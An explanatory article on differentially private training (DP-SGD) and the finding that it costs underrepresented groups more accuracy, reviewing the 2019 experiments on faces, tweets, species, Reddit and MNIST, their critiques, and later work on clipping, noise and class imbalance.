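# Unequal accuracy losses under differentially private training: the 2019 finding and its tests in vision and medicine

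## Differentially private training and how its cost to each group is measured

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record in a set of personal data changes the probability of any output computed from that data by only a bounded amount. NIST, the US standards agency, lists large technology corporations and the US Census Bureau as successful users. The guarantee can also cover a trained machine-learning model, since the model is an output computed from data. Models need such protection because attacks have extracted memorized training examples from language models and image classifiers, according to work cited by Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*.

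The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which usually reduces accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, reported that underrepresented groups lose more accuracy than others. Researchers have since disagreed about how general the effect is and what causes it, partly because a group's loss can be measured in several ways that can give conflicting results.

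### What the guarantee permits

Take two datasets, D and D′, that match except that one contains a single extra record. Let M be a randomized procedure, such as a training run, and let S be any set of possible outputs, for instance all the models that label a certain X-ray as pneumonia. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

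The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Ignoring δ, one record at ε = 1 can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e, about 2.7, so something with a chance of 1 in 1,000 without the record has a chance of at most 2.7 in 1,000 with it. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, so one person's data could raise the chance of an outcome from 1 in 10,000 to almost 30 per cent. These are upper bounds for the worst possible pair of datasets and the worst possible outcome, so the protection may be stronger in practice than they suggest. Berrada and colleagues give a more concrete interpretation for DP-SGD. At ε = 8, an attacker who knows that exactly one of at least 18 equally likely people was in the training data cannot identify that person with better than even odds.

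*How to DP-fy ML*, a practical survey by Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), classes ε ≤ 1 as strong and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable. Above 10, they argue, the value of ε alone is not enough evidence of anonymity. They admit that a value near 10 may look dubious to a purist, but defend it partly on the grounds that the usual proofs assume an attacker who sees every intermediate step of training, whereas in practice only the finished model is released. Experiments on unequal accuracy mostly use values between 1 and 10. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, for example, aimed for ε below 10.

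The δ term lets the bound fail by a small amount. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being fully exposed, so the expected number of exposures among n records is δn. Researchers therefore usually set δ well below 1/n. With the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD, the bound loosens gradually rather than failing abruptly.

The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as a record, which in DP-SGD is normally a single training example. Someone who contributes 20 examples, each with ε = 2, has a guarantee of only ε = 40 as a person, by the standard conversion that Ponomareva and colleagues work through. Two models with the same ε may therefore protect people quite differently. Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version of the official US advice on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, in March 2025.

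### DP-SGD, step by step

A neural network has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and is trained to reduce a loss function that penalizes wrong predictions. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times.

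Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the private version for deep networks. It would be simpler to train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. The trouble is that nobody has a useful bound on how far a deep network's final parameters depend on one record, and noise large enough for the worst case would wreck the model. Abadi and colleagues therefore limit each record's influence inside every step:

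1. Draw a batch. Each of the N training examples enters with probability q, independently of the others, so the batch holds about B = qN examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping bound C. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged and one of length 4 shrinks to a quarter.
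4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every coordinate. The number z is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B and move the parameters against the result, by a distance that the learning rate η sets.

In one line:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\,z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

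(Notation varies. Many papers write σ for z. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write S for the clipping bound and σ for the noise itself, so that z = σ/S.)

A raw gradient can be arbitrarily long, so no finite amount of noise could hide every possible gradient. Clipping limits each example's effect on the sum to at most C, and noise proportional to C masks that effect. Anything computed from the noisy sum, including the final model, keeps the same privacy guarantee as long as the computation does not use the data again. Clipping applies the same limit to every example, but it shortens long gradients more, and some groups have more examples with long gradients.

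### From noise, batch size and steps to ε

Each training step leaks a little information about the data, and a calculation called the privacy accountant combines the leakage from all the steps into one ε. It tracks the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under D to its probability under D′. This loss is random because the noise is random, and the training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the probability that the loss exceeds ε is at most δ.

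Adding up the ε of every step gives a total too large to be useful over thousands of steps. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues gives a tighter bound. At each step it bounds the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × loss) for a range of values of λ. These bounds add up across steps, and a final conversion uses the λ that gives the best result. In their example, each batch holds 1 per cent of the data, z is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training runs for 10,000 steps. The moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, whereas the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. The training and the resulting accuracy are the same in both cases, so ε in papers from different years may differ simply because the later one uses a better proof.

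Only three training settings enter the calculation once δ is fixed: the noise multiplier, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. The clipping bound drops out, because the noise scales with it. Random sampling works in the user's favour, since an attacker cannot tell whether a given record took part in a given step. Berrada and colleagues give a rough rule,

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{B\sqrt{T}}{zN}.$$

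Quadrupling the number of steps doubles ε, and doubling the noise halves it. A dataset a tenth of the size needs about ten times the noise multiplier for the same ε, which makes private training harder for a single hospital. The rule should be used only for proportions. With the settings of the 2016 example, it gives an ε of 0.25 instead of 1.26. For a realistic case, Ponomareva and colleagues use a million examples, batches of 5,000, z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A moments-type accountant gives ε = 1.2 after one pass through the data and 4.95 after a hundred, so the first pass adds far more to ε than any later one. A newer accountant lowers these figures to 0.59 and 4.62.

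The calculation of ε assumes that each example enters each batch independently. Most software instead shuffles the data and splits it into batches of fixed size. According to the same survey, many papers, starting with the 2016 experiments, trained on shuffled data but reported the ε for independent sampling, and whether shuffling protects privacy equally well was still an open question in 2023. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also used a fixed batch size. This mismatch casts some doubt on the reported ε but does not affect the accuracy figures.

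Batch normalization, a common component of image networks, is incompatible with the procedure because it rescales the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. This makes each example's gradient depend on every other example in the batch. Removing one patient changes the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits what that patient contributed to the sum. Researchers usually switch to layer normalization or group normalization, which work on one example at a time (the "groups" here are channels of the network, not groups of people), or to a network designed to work without normalization. If only the non-private network keeps batch normalization, the difference between the two networks reflects both the effect of privacy and the change of architecture.

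### Hyperparameters, pre-training and fine-tuning

Hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training: the learning rate η, the batch size B, the number of passes through the data (epochs), the optimizer and, in DP-SGD, also C and z. Values that work well for ordinary training often work poorly for DP-SGD. Private training tends to gain from much larger batches, because dividing the noise by a larger B shrinks it, though beyond some size the extra noise needed to keep the same privacy guarantee cancels the gain. The best values of C and η also depend on each other. When nearly every gradient exceeds the bound C, halving C and doubling η leaves the step unchanged.

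Finding good hyperparameter values takes many training runs on the private data, and each run leaks some information about it. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, point out that taking the values from a non-private model doesn't avoid this problem, because those values also came from the data and the resulting privacy loss is not counted. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov state that their ε does not account for repeated runs.

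Pre-training means training a model first on other data, usually public. Fine-tuning then continues training it on the data of interest, here with DP-SGD, so the model has less left to learn during the noisy steps. This can raise accuracy a great deal. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the best private model trained without extra data had reached 32.4 per cent accuracy at ε = 8 when Ponomareva and colleagues wrote their survey, against 76.8 per cent for the same network without privacy. In 2023 Berrada and colleagues reached 88.5 per cent at the same ε. Their network had been pre-trained on 4 billion web images, but it was also far larger, so one cannot credit the whole gain to pre-training. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it does not protect people whose pictures were in the pre-training collection.

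### Measuring what a group loses

A group is any subset of the data whose accuracy someone measures separately. It may be a sex, an age band or a skin-colour category, but also a class, such as all images of the digit 8. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, define the privacy cost of group k as

$$\pi_k=\mathrm{acc}(\theta^*;D_k)-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{acc}(\tilde\theta;D_k)\big],$$

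where θ* stands for the non-private parameters, θ̃ for the private ones and D_k for the group's data. The expectation is there because the noise makes every private run come out differently, so a single run is weak evidence. Small groups make this worse. With 100 test examples and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points before the training noise even comes in.

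The gap between groups a and b is |π_a − π_b|, and "disparate impact" in this literature means that the gap is not zero. The term comes from discrimination law but is not used here in its legal sense. The absolute value doesn't show which group lost more accuracy, so the gap is informative only alongside the two groups' losses.

Theoretical work prefers the loss to accuracy, because the loss changes smoothly and allows calculus. Excessive risk is the loss-based counterpart of privacy cost:

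$$R_k=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\tilde\theta;D_k)\big]-\mathcal L(\theta^*;D_k).$$

Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a classifier's probability for the correct one of two answers falls from 0.95 to 0.55, its answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change, but the usual logarithmic loss rises from 0.05 to 0.60. Papers also define the gap differently. Esipova and colleagues compare two groups with each other, while *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (Tran, Dinh and Fioretto, 2021) compares each group with the whole population, |R_a − R|. Under the second definition, a group that makes up 95 per cent of the data will always show a small gap because it is nearly the whole population.

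Medical studies mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. They use it because disease is often rare. If 5 per cent of scans show a tumour, a model that labels every scan healthy is 95 per cent accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. However, AUROC measures only ranking. If private training lowered all of one group's scores by the same amount, that group's AUROC would not change, but more of its sick patients would fall below the threshold for a diagnosis.

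Other measures look at the kind of prediction or error. For a model that answers yes or no, Demelius and colleagues list these among others:

- Demographic parity: the model answers yes equally often in both groups.
- Equal opportunity: among true positives-to-be, the people for whom yes is correct, the model wrongly answers no equally often in both groups.
- Equalized odds: the rate of wrong noes and the rate of wrong yeses are both equal across the groups.
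- Predictive parity: a yes is correct equally often in both groups.

Equal accuracy, or accuracy parity, is the measure that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose.

### Two questions that need separate answers

Each of those fairness definitions describes a single model. Applied to the private model, they show whether it treats groups unequally. Showing whether privacy increased the inequality also requires a non-private model for comparison. Researchers often shift between these two questions, and the answers can differ. The first case below comes from *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023), which studies a different private training method. The second is the reverse case.

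| | Accuracy without privacy (A, B) | Accuracy with privacy (A, B) | Accuracy gap in the private model | Privacy cost (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | 90%, 80% | 70%, 70% | 0 points | 20, 10 points |
| Case 2 | 90%, 80% | 85%, 75% | 10 points | 5, 5 points |

In case 1, the private model is equally accurate for both groups, although private training lowered group A's accuracy twice as much as group B's. In case 2, the private model is clearly more accurate for one group, but private training did not add to the gap. A hospital deciding whether to install the private model should care about each group's final accuracy, while someone studying the effects of DP-SGD needs to know how much accuracy each group lost because of it.

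Privacy cost can also be misleading. A group on which a two-way classifier scores 55 per cent is only 5 points above chance, so its accuracy has little room to fall and its privacy cost will tend to be small, however poorly the model serves it. When the noise ruins a model for everyone, every group's accuracy falls towards chance and the accuracy gap closes without the model serving any group better.

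Models trained without differential privacy are seldom equally accurate for every group. Commercial face-recognition systems were already well known for uneven accuracy before 2019, and Berrada and colleagues note that non-private chest X-ray models can underdiagnose some patients depending on their race, age, sex or type of insurance. Researchers therefore cannot attribute a gap in a private model to DP-SGD until they have measured the gap between the same groups in a comparable model trained without it.

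## The 2019 experiments on faces, tweets, species and next-word prediction

By 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru had tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, balanced by gender and skin type. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) recounts that all three classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women than on darker-skinned men or on lighter-skinned people of either sex. Meanwhile, image classifiers and language models trained with DP-SGD had reached values of ε below 10 with what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a modest loss of test accuracy.

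But test accuracy is an average, so a group that makes up 2 per cent of the test set can lose 50 points of accuracy while the average falls by only one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore trained networks with and without differential privacy on four kinds of data and compared the accuracy for each group. In the published version, they credit the species experiment to a third author, Omid Poursaeed.

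| Task | Network | Training data | Noise multiplier z | ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender from a face | ResNet18, 11 million parameters | 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces | 1.0 and 0.8 | 5.69 and 9.16 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | LSTM, 4.7 million parameters | 60,000 Standard American English and 1,000 African-American English tweets | 1.0 and 0.7 | 3.87 and 8.99 |
| Type of plant or animal | Inception V3, 27 million parameters | 60,000 photographs in 8 classes | 0.6 | 4.67 |
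| Next word | LSTM, 10 million parameters | Posts by 80,000 Reddit users | about 0.01 | above 10, value not given |

(An LSTM is a type of network that reads text one word at a time. Both image networks started from pre-training on ImageNet.)

The paper shows group accuracies for the first three tasks only in charts, so it is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

### Faces

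The lighter-skinned faces came from Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs, and the darker-skinned ones from UTKFace. Private training lowered the accuracy of gender classification more for the darker-skinned faces. The 5,000 test images had the same 59 to 1 split as the training images, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people. With so few images, chance alone could move the measured accuracy for that group by several points.

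A bigger problem is that the faces came from two collections. In *Author Response for Submission 8969*, their reply to the conference referees, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that some lighter-skinned people in Diversity in Faces were labelled "dark-skinned". That is a good reason to take the darker-skinned faces from UTKFace instead, but it means that the two groups differed in the source of their photographs as well as in skin colour and number. Comparison with the non-private model only partly controls for this. It cancels out any extra difficulty of the UTKFace images if that difficulty affects both models equally, but not if 500 unfamiliar-looking images are enough for ordinary training and too few once clipping and noise weaken what the network learns from each.

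For the age experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided this problem by drawing 60,000 images at random from Diversity in Faces alone. They divided people into 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin colour combined, and plotted each subgroup's change in accuracy under private training. Smaller subgroups tended to lose more accuracy, as did subgroups on which the non-private model was already less accurate. The researchers call this second pattern "the poor get poorer".

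Chance is unlikely to explain the second pattern. A subgroup whose non-private accuracy was low through bad luck would tend to recover in the private model, so random error should make initially inaccurate subgroups appear to lose less accuracy. It is harder to tell whether size or initial accuracy matters, because the small subgroups were probably often the inaccurate ones too, and the paper plots the two separately.

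### Tweets with an added emoji

The tweets came from a corpus of about 8 million that US users posted from mobile phones in 2013. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the corpus's creators inferred the writers' dialect from location data, then checked that the tweets they labelled African-American English differed from the others in the expected phonology and syntax.

The sentiment labels were also automatic. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had labelled tweets as positive or negative by their emojis, then deleted the emojis so that a network had to judge from the words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the same labelling method and took equal numbers of positive and negative tweets in each dialect. After two days of training, the private network still performed worse than the non-private one. To make the task easier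 and the training faster, they gave each tweet a 90 per cent chance of receiving a special emoji, chosen according to the tweet's sentiment and dialect.

The emojis change what the experiment measures, because a network could do well by learning what four of them stand for, one for each combination of sentiment and dialect. If it learned all four and guessed on the tweets without an emoji, it would score 95 per cent. Each Standard American English emoji appeared on about 27,000 training tweets, and each African-American English emoji on about 450. All the networks classified the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but the private networks did much worse than the non-private one on the African-American English tweets.

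The added emojis arguably make this a cleaner test of group size than the original task, because they are about equally easy to recognize in either dialect. But the result is weak evidence about sentiment analysis of African-American English. The two dialects share most of their words, so a network can normally apply much of what it learns from one to the other. Using separate emojis for each dialect removes much of that benefit and may have made the accuracy loss larger than it would be on unaltered tweets.

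*Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) criticizes the 2019 test for relying on one dataset, one measure of bias and a network built on GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors. It uses BERT, a pre-trained language model, to retest the question on several datasets and measures of bias.

### Birds, fish and reptiles

The species data came from iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. The task was to name the broad class, such as birds or insects. Poursaeed dropped the rarest classes and kept 8 of the 14. The largest, birds, had 20,574 images, and the smallest, ray-finned fishes, had 1,119. This 18-to-1 imbalance was already in the data and was much milder than those in the face and tweet experiments.

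The private network almost matched the non-private one on the large classes and did clearly worse on the smaller ones. Reptiles were an exception. Both networks recognized them well even though they were relatively scarce in the training data, so a class's share of the private data did not determine how much accuracy it lost. The paper does not explain the exception. Pre-training may be the reason, because ImageNet contains dozens of categories of snakes, lizards and turtles, and the network may have needed few further examples.

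The private network was also trained in small batches, because the images were large and the graphics card could hold only 32 at a time. As a result, the averaged gradient had about five or six times as much noise per coordinate as in the face experiment, which used batches of 256. Private training took 3.5 hours per pass through the data and about four days in total, compared with eight hours for the full non-private run. After brief trials, the full private training therefore used a single set of hyperparameters. Accuracy levelled off and then fell with further training, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tentatively attributed to the sensitivity of large networks to noise.

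Better hyperparameters might have reduced the accuracy loss on small classes. Other researchers had suggested that tuning them directly on the private model could make it about as fair as a non-private one, and Demelius and colleagues re-examined that possibility in 2025.

### The next word on Reddit

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the language model with federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them. The private version clips each participant's whole update and adds noise to the average, so it protects a person's complete contribution instead of a single post. They used posts from November 2017 by users who had written between 150 and 500 of them. They kept the 50,000 most frequent words and replaced everything else, including emojis, with one placeholder for unknown words.

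This model provided very little privacy. Each round averaged the updates of 100 participants, with a clipping bound of 10 in one of the two private models, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each parameter of the average. The paper's formula then gives a noise multiplier of 0.01. One participant could shift the average by up to 0.1, which is 100 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that privacy suffered because they could not use 5,000 participants per round, as in the earlier work they followed. The experiment still tests how clipping and noise affect learning. Across 10 million parameters, even this noise adds up to a vector about a third as long as the longest possible average update.

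Overall accuracy hardly changed. The non-private model predicted 18.3 per cent of words correctly, and the private ones just over 18 per cent after two or three times as much training. But the private models used a narrower range of words, and their accuracy varied with the size of a participant's vocabulary:

- For participants who used about 500 to 1,000 different words, the private model was less accurate than the non-private one.
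- For those with large vocabularies, the two were about equally accurate.
- For those with extremely small vocabularies, the private model was much more accurate.

The last result is largely due to how the data was prepared. People with tiny vocabularies had mostly posted emojis and special symbols, and preprocessing replaced all of these with the same placeholder. A model biased towards the most common tokens will often predict that placeholder and be right.

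Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the model's bias toward simple writing to how training proceeds. Early on, the model predicts only the most popular words. Participants who write simply produce short updates that escape clipping and point in similar directions, so they reinforce one another and withstand the noise. Unusual texts produce long updates, but clipping removes most of their length and the noise then easily overwhelms them. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that users with the largest vocabularies should lose the most accuracy, and they did not. The paper's introduction nonetheless lists users with bigger vocabularies as the ones who lose accuracy.

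### The referees' objections

NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the three referees' reports. Two were favourable, while the third questioned the methods and the novelty of the results.

One of the favourable referees asked how easily the authors could add error bars to the bar charts, and saw no clear trend in the plot of age subgroups by size. The critical referee thought the age plots showed very little without a trend line or statistical analysis. These complaints are fair, because the tweet experiment used only one private network at each value of ε, and the published text does not report how much group accuracies vary between runs.

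The critical referee also objected that a ratio of about 60 to 1 does not resemble the population of the United States or the world. The authors replied that they had chosen it to measure the effect on underrepresented classes, not to reflect any country. The choice is reasonable for testing whether an effect exists, but it does not show how large the effect would be at ordinary proportions.

In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) studied this question by training a smile detector on 30,000 celebrity portraits and varying the share of men from 30 per cent down to 0.1 per cent. The accuracy gap between women and men barely changed until the share reached 0.1 per cent, or 30 portraits, although they report that private training added about 5 points of disparity even at 30 per cent. Darker-skinned faces made up 1.7 per cent of the 2019 training set, within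 the range where the degree of imbalance made little difference to the smile detector. The tasks and groups differ, so the comparison is loose, but it adds to the suspicion that the change of photograph collection contributed to the 2019 result.

The most serious objection was that the experiments lacked a balanced control. If accuracy falls more on darker-skinned faces when the training set has 500 of them, the cause may be their number or something that makes those images harder to learn. Training on equal numbers of both groups would help separate these causes. The authors answered that more data per class usually helps, but they did not add such a control to the four applied experiments. They varied class size only in their separate tests on handwritten digits.

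Xu, Du and Wu (2020) ran a control for the digit experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*. With about 6,000 examples of each digit, private training lowered accuracy by about 7.2 points on 8s and 8.5 points on 2s. When they cut the number of 8s to 500, accuracy fell by 68 points on 8s and 7.1 points on 2s. The 8s therefore lost more accuracy than the 2s only when 8s were rare.

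However, groups of equal size could still lose different amounts of accuracy. In a census sample with 14,000 men and 14,000 women, Xu and colleagues found that private training reduced an income classifier's accuracy by 5.4 points for men and 1.9 for women. Nor did "the poor get poorer" always hold. In Dutch census data with almost equal numbers of each sex, the non-private model was more accurate for men (80.1 per cent) than for women (77.4 per cent), but private training reduced accuracy by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women.

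Something besides group size affected accuracy in the census data, and the 2019 paper says that groups with "complex" data lose more. The critical referee pointed out that the paper never defines the word and gives no argument that reptiles are a less complex class than the others. The authors offered the vocabulary experiment as evidence, which is weak support given the result for large vocabularies. Later theorists looked for properties they could measure. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, names the size of the input vectors and their distance from the decision boundary, near which a small change in the parameters can flip the answer. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) adds differences between groups in the size of the features that a network must learn.

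The referees also thought the claim was too broad. Clipping is one way to limit a record's influence, and a different private training method might distribute the losses differently. In the decision NeurIPS published, the area chair accepted the paper but urged limiting its title, abstract and text to what the experiments supported. The published abstract specifies DP-SGD, but the title still refers to differential privacy without qualification.

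## Experiments that isolate clipping, noise and group size

To find out which part of DP-SGD caused the unequal losses, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. A private training run on MNIST took about four hours, while one on photographs could take more than a day, too long to repeat for every combination of settings. With the shorter runs, they could turn clipping and noise on and off separately and change other settings one at a time.

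They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. They chose 8 because an ordinary network missed it more often than any other digit. That makes the 8s hard as well as rare, but the balanced control that Xu and colleagues ran later suggests that rarity did most of the damage. For comparison they used the digit 2, which the network seldom confuses with 8. The network had 431,000 parameters and trained for 60 epochs in batches of 256, with C = 1, z = 0.8 and ε = 6.23. (The true ε is slightly higher, because they calculated it for 60,000 images and used only 54,649.)

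### Clipping and noise, apart and together

Compared with training without privacy, DP-SGD reduced the network's accuracy on the 8s from 97 to 77 per cent and on the 2s from 99 to 98 per cent. Other runs used only clipping or only noise. Neither gives a privacy guarantee alone, so these runs serve only to diagnose the problem.

| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Length of the average gradient, 8s | Length of the average gradient, common digits |
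| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clipping, no noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs | below 3 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs | not reported |
| Noise only | 93% | high at first, then a quick fall | not reported |
| Both | 77% | 170, still 110 after 60 epochs | 23, falling to 11 |

The 8s lost 20 points. The two effects separately add up to only 8 points, so more than half of the loss comes from combining them.

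The gradient lengths suggest why. In ordinary training, longer gradients partly make up for having fewer examples. Each common digit outnumbers the 8s by 12 to 1, but the average gradient of the 8s is at first more than four times as long, so their combined effect on the parameters is at least a third of another digit's. The network learns the 8s, and their gradients shrink. Clipping removes this compensation by shortening gradients of length 170 and length 23 alike to length 1. The network keeps getting 8s wrong, so their gradients stay long and clipping keeps removing more than 99 per cent of their length.

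The starting gradient lengths of 12, 116 and 170 are presumably averages over the first epoch. They can't all describe the first step, because clipping cannot affect the gradients of a network that has not started training. By the end of that epoch, a clipped network may have learned the common digits and come to misclassify 8s with high confidence, in which case clipping causes some of the long gradients that it then shortens.

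Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that noise alone did little harm because noise of size 0.8 has little effect on unclipped gradients longer than 20. They suggest that clipping alone did little harm because the updates from the 8s, though short, were free of noise and could still adjust the parts of the network that other digits don't use. They also say that noise alone causes no disparate loss, although in their results the 8s still lost 4 points.

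Later work on another dataset supports the interaction between clipping and noise. In *Inference and Interference*, Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without clipping, noise at the level needed for ε = 1 left the final accuracy unchanged. Clipping alone slowed the training. They propose that noise moves the network away from a good solution, and that large gradients can bring it back but clipped gradients are too small to do so.

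Watson and colleagues also switched methods partway through training. Networks that started with ordinary training and finished with DP-SGD did about as badly as those trained with DP-SGD throughout, while networks that started with DP-SGD and finished with ordinary training recovered. A poor start therefore doesn't fully explain the loss in accuracy. Because they measured overall accuracy, their experiments support the mechanism but don't show that it affects groups unequally.

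### A worked example with ten gradients

Clipping can change the direction of the summed gradient, as in this example of a network with two parameters and a batch of ten examples. Nine examples belong to the majority, and each has the gradient (1, 0). One belongs to the minority and has the gradient (0, 10). Clipping to norm C = 1 leaves the majority gradients unchanged and shrinks the minority gradient to (0, 1). The sum changes from (9, 10) to (9, 1), which turns it by about 42 degrees, so that it points almost entirely in the direction of the majority gradients.

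With z = 0.8, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.8. The table gives each group's signal as a multiple of the noise, and adds a second private case with a larger clipping bound.

| | Sum of gradients | Noise per coordinate | Majority signal ÷ noise | Minority signal ÷ noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise without clipping | (9, 10) | 0.8 | 11.25 | 12.5 |
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | (9, 1) | 0.8 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
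| DP-SGD, C = 10 | (9, 10) | 8 | 1.125 | 1.25 |

Raising the clipping bound to 10 restores the gradient's direction, but the noise grows with the bound, so it still drowns out the minority signal and now the majority signal too.

The same thing happens in a network of any size. Suppose n examples push the parameters in some direction, given by a vector u of length 1. After clipping, each gradient ḡᵢ has length at most C, so

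$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle u,\bar g_i\rangle\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \bar g_i\rVert\;\le\; nC .$$

The noise along u has standard deviation zC. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\;\le\;\frac{nC}{zC}=\frac{n}{z},$$

and C has dropped out. In one step, n examples can contribute at most n/z standard deviations of noise along any direction, whatever the clipping bound. They reach that limit only if all their gradients are at least as long as C and point the same way. Without clipping there is no limit, since one long gradient can outweigh any fixed amount of noise.

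In the MNIST experiment, a batch of 256 held 2.3 images of an 8 on average, so their clipped gradients could add up to at most 2.9 standard deviations of the added noise. The limit for another digit, with about 28 images per batch, was 35 standard deviations.

This limit is less restrictive over many steps, because a steady push adds up in proportion to the number of steps T, while independent noise grows only with √T. The MNIST run had about 12,800 steps, so a group of 2.3 images per batch that always pushed in the same direction could reach a total of about 330 standard deviations of the accumulated noise. In practice, the useful direction changes as the network changes. Noise also affects all the other directions. Across 431,000 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 525 per step, while the sum of a batch's 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. Watson and colleagues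 tried 100 random directions away from a well-trained network and found that the loss rose quickly in every one, so noise in irrelevant directions also does harm.

### Batch size, training length and class size

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also varied the noise multiplier. For each privacy level they tried several clipping bounds and kept the best result, but the accuracy gap between the 2s and the 8s was still at least 20 points, compared with less than 3 points without differential privacy. Changing the learning rate had the same effect as changing the clipping bound, as expected when nearly every gradient exceeds the bound.

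In the 2019 experiment, larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε. A batch four times as large contains four times as many 8s, so with z fixed the limit n/z rises fourfold. With the number of epochs fixed, there are a quarter as many steps, and by the rough rule given earlier, z must double to keep ε fixed too. The limit then doubles for each step but stays the same over the whole training run. At least part of the improvement therefore came from weaker privacy.

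Longer training did not help much. Accuracy levelled off below that of the ordinary network while ε kept rising.

Class size affected the accuracy of both private and ordinary networks, and the effect became large when only 50 images of the digit 8 remained. About four in five batches then contained no 8s, and no network with ε below 10 learned the digit. The ordinary network also got worse, so privacy does not explain the whole loss.

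The digits differ in shape as well as in how many examples each has. Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025) varied class size alone in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*. They generated 8,192 random inputs and assigned them to 255 classes regardless of content. Class sizes ranged from 1,024 examples in the largest class to 8 in each of the 128 smallest, and eight classes had 128 each. They trained a linear model on all the data at every step with z = 10, so the limit n/z is 102 for the largest class, 13 for the classes of 128 and 0.8 for the smallest. Private gradient descent fitted 100 per cent of the largest class and none of the classes of 128. The pattern was much the same with a clipping bound of 10 instead of 1.

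Clipping limits the gradient of each example separately, not the total for each class. Tang and colleagues found that gradients from the same class tended to point the same way, while those from different classes were nearly at right angles. With or without clipping, the gradients from one class therefore add up to a total roughly proportional to its number of examples, so small classes still contribute less to each update.

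The limit explains only part of the result. Adam is an optimizer that scales each parameter's step according to an estimate of the typical size of its recent gradients. With the same noise multiplier, a private version that corrects this estimate for the added noise fitted 47 per cent of the examples in the classes of 128 and 87.5 per cent of those in the largest class. Ordinary gradient descent also learns rare classes slowly without privacy, so some of the failure is due to the optimizer. The labels were unrelated to the inputs, so accuracy here measures memorization of the training data and is little guide to performance on new examples.

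A common class can also contain rare examples. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved that clipping and noise together make a two-layer network memorize atypical examples less well, and their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported this result. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, the digits that a private network misclassified included more badly written ones, though bad handwriting also causes errors in ordinary networks.

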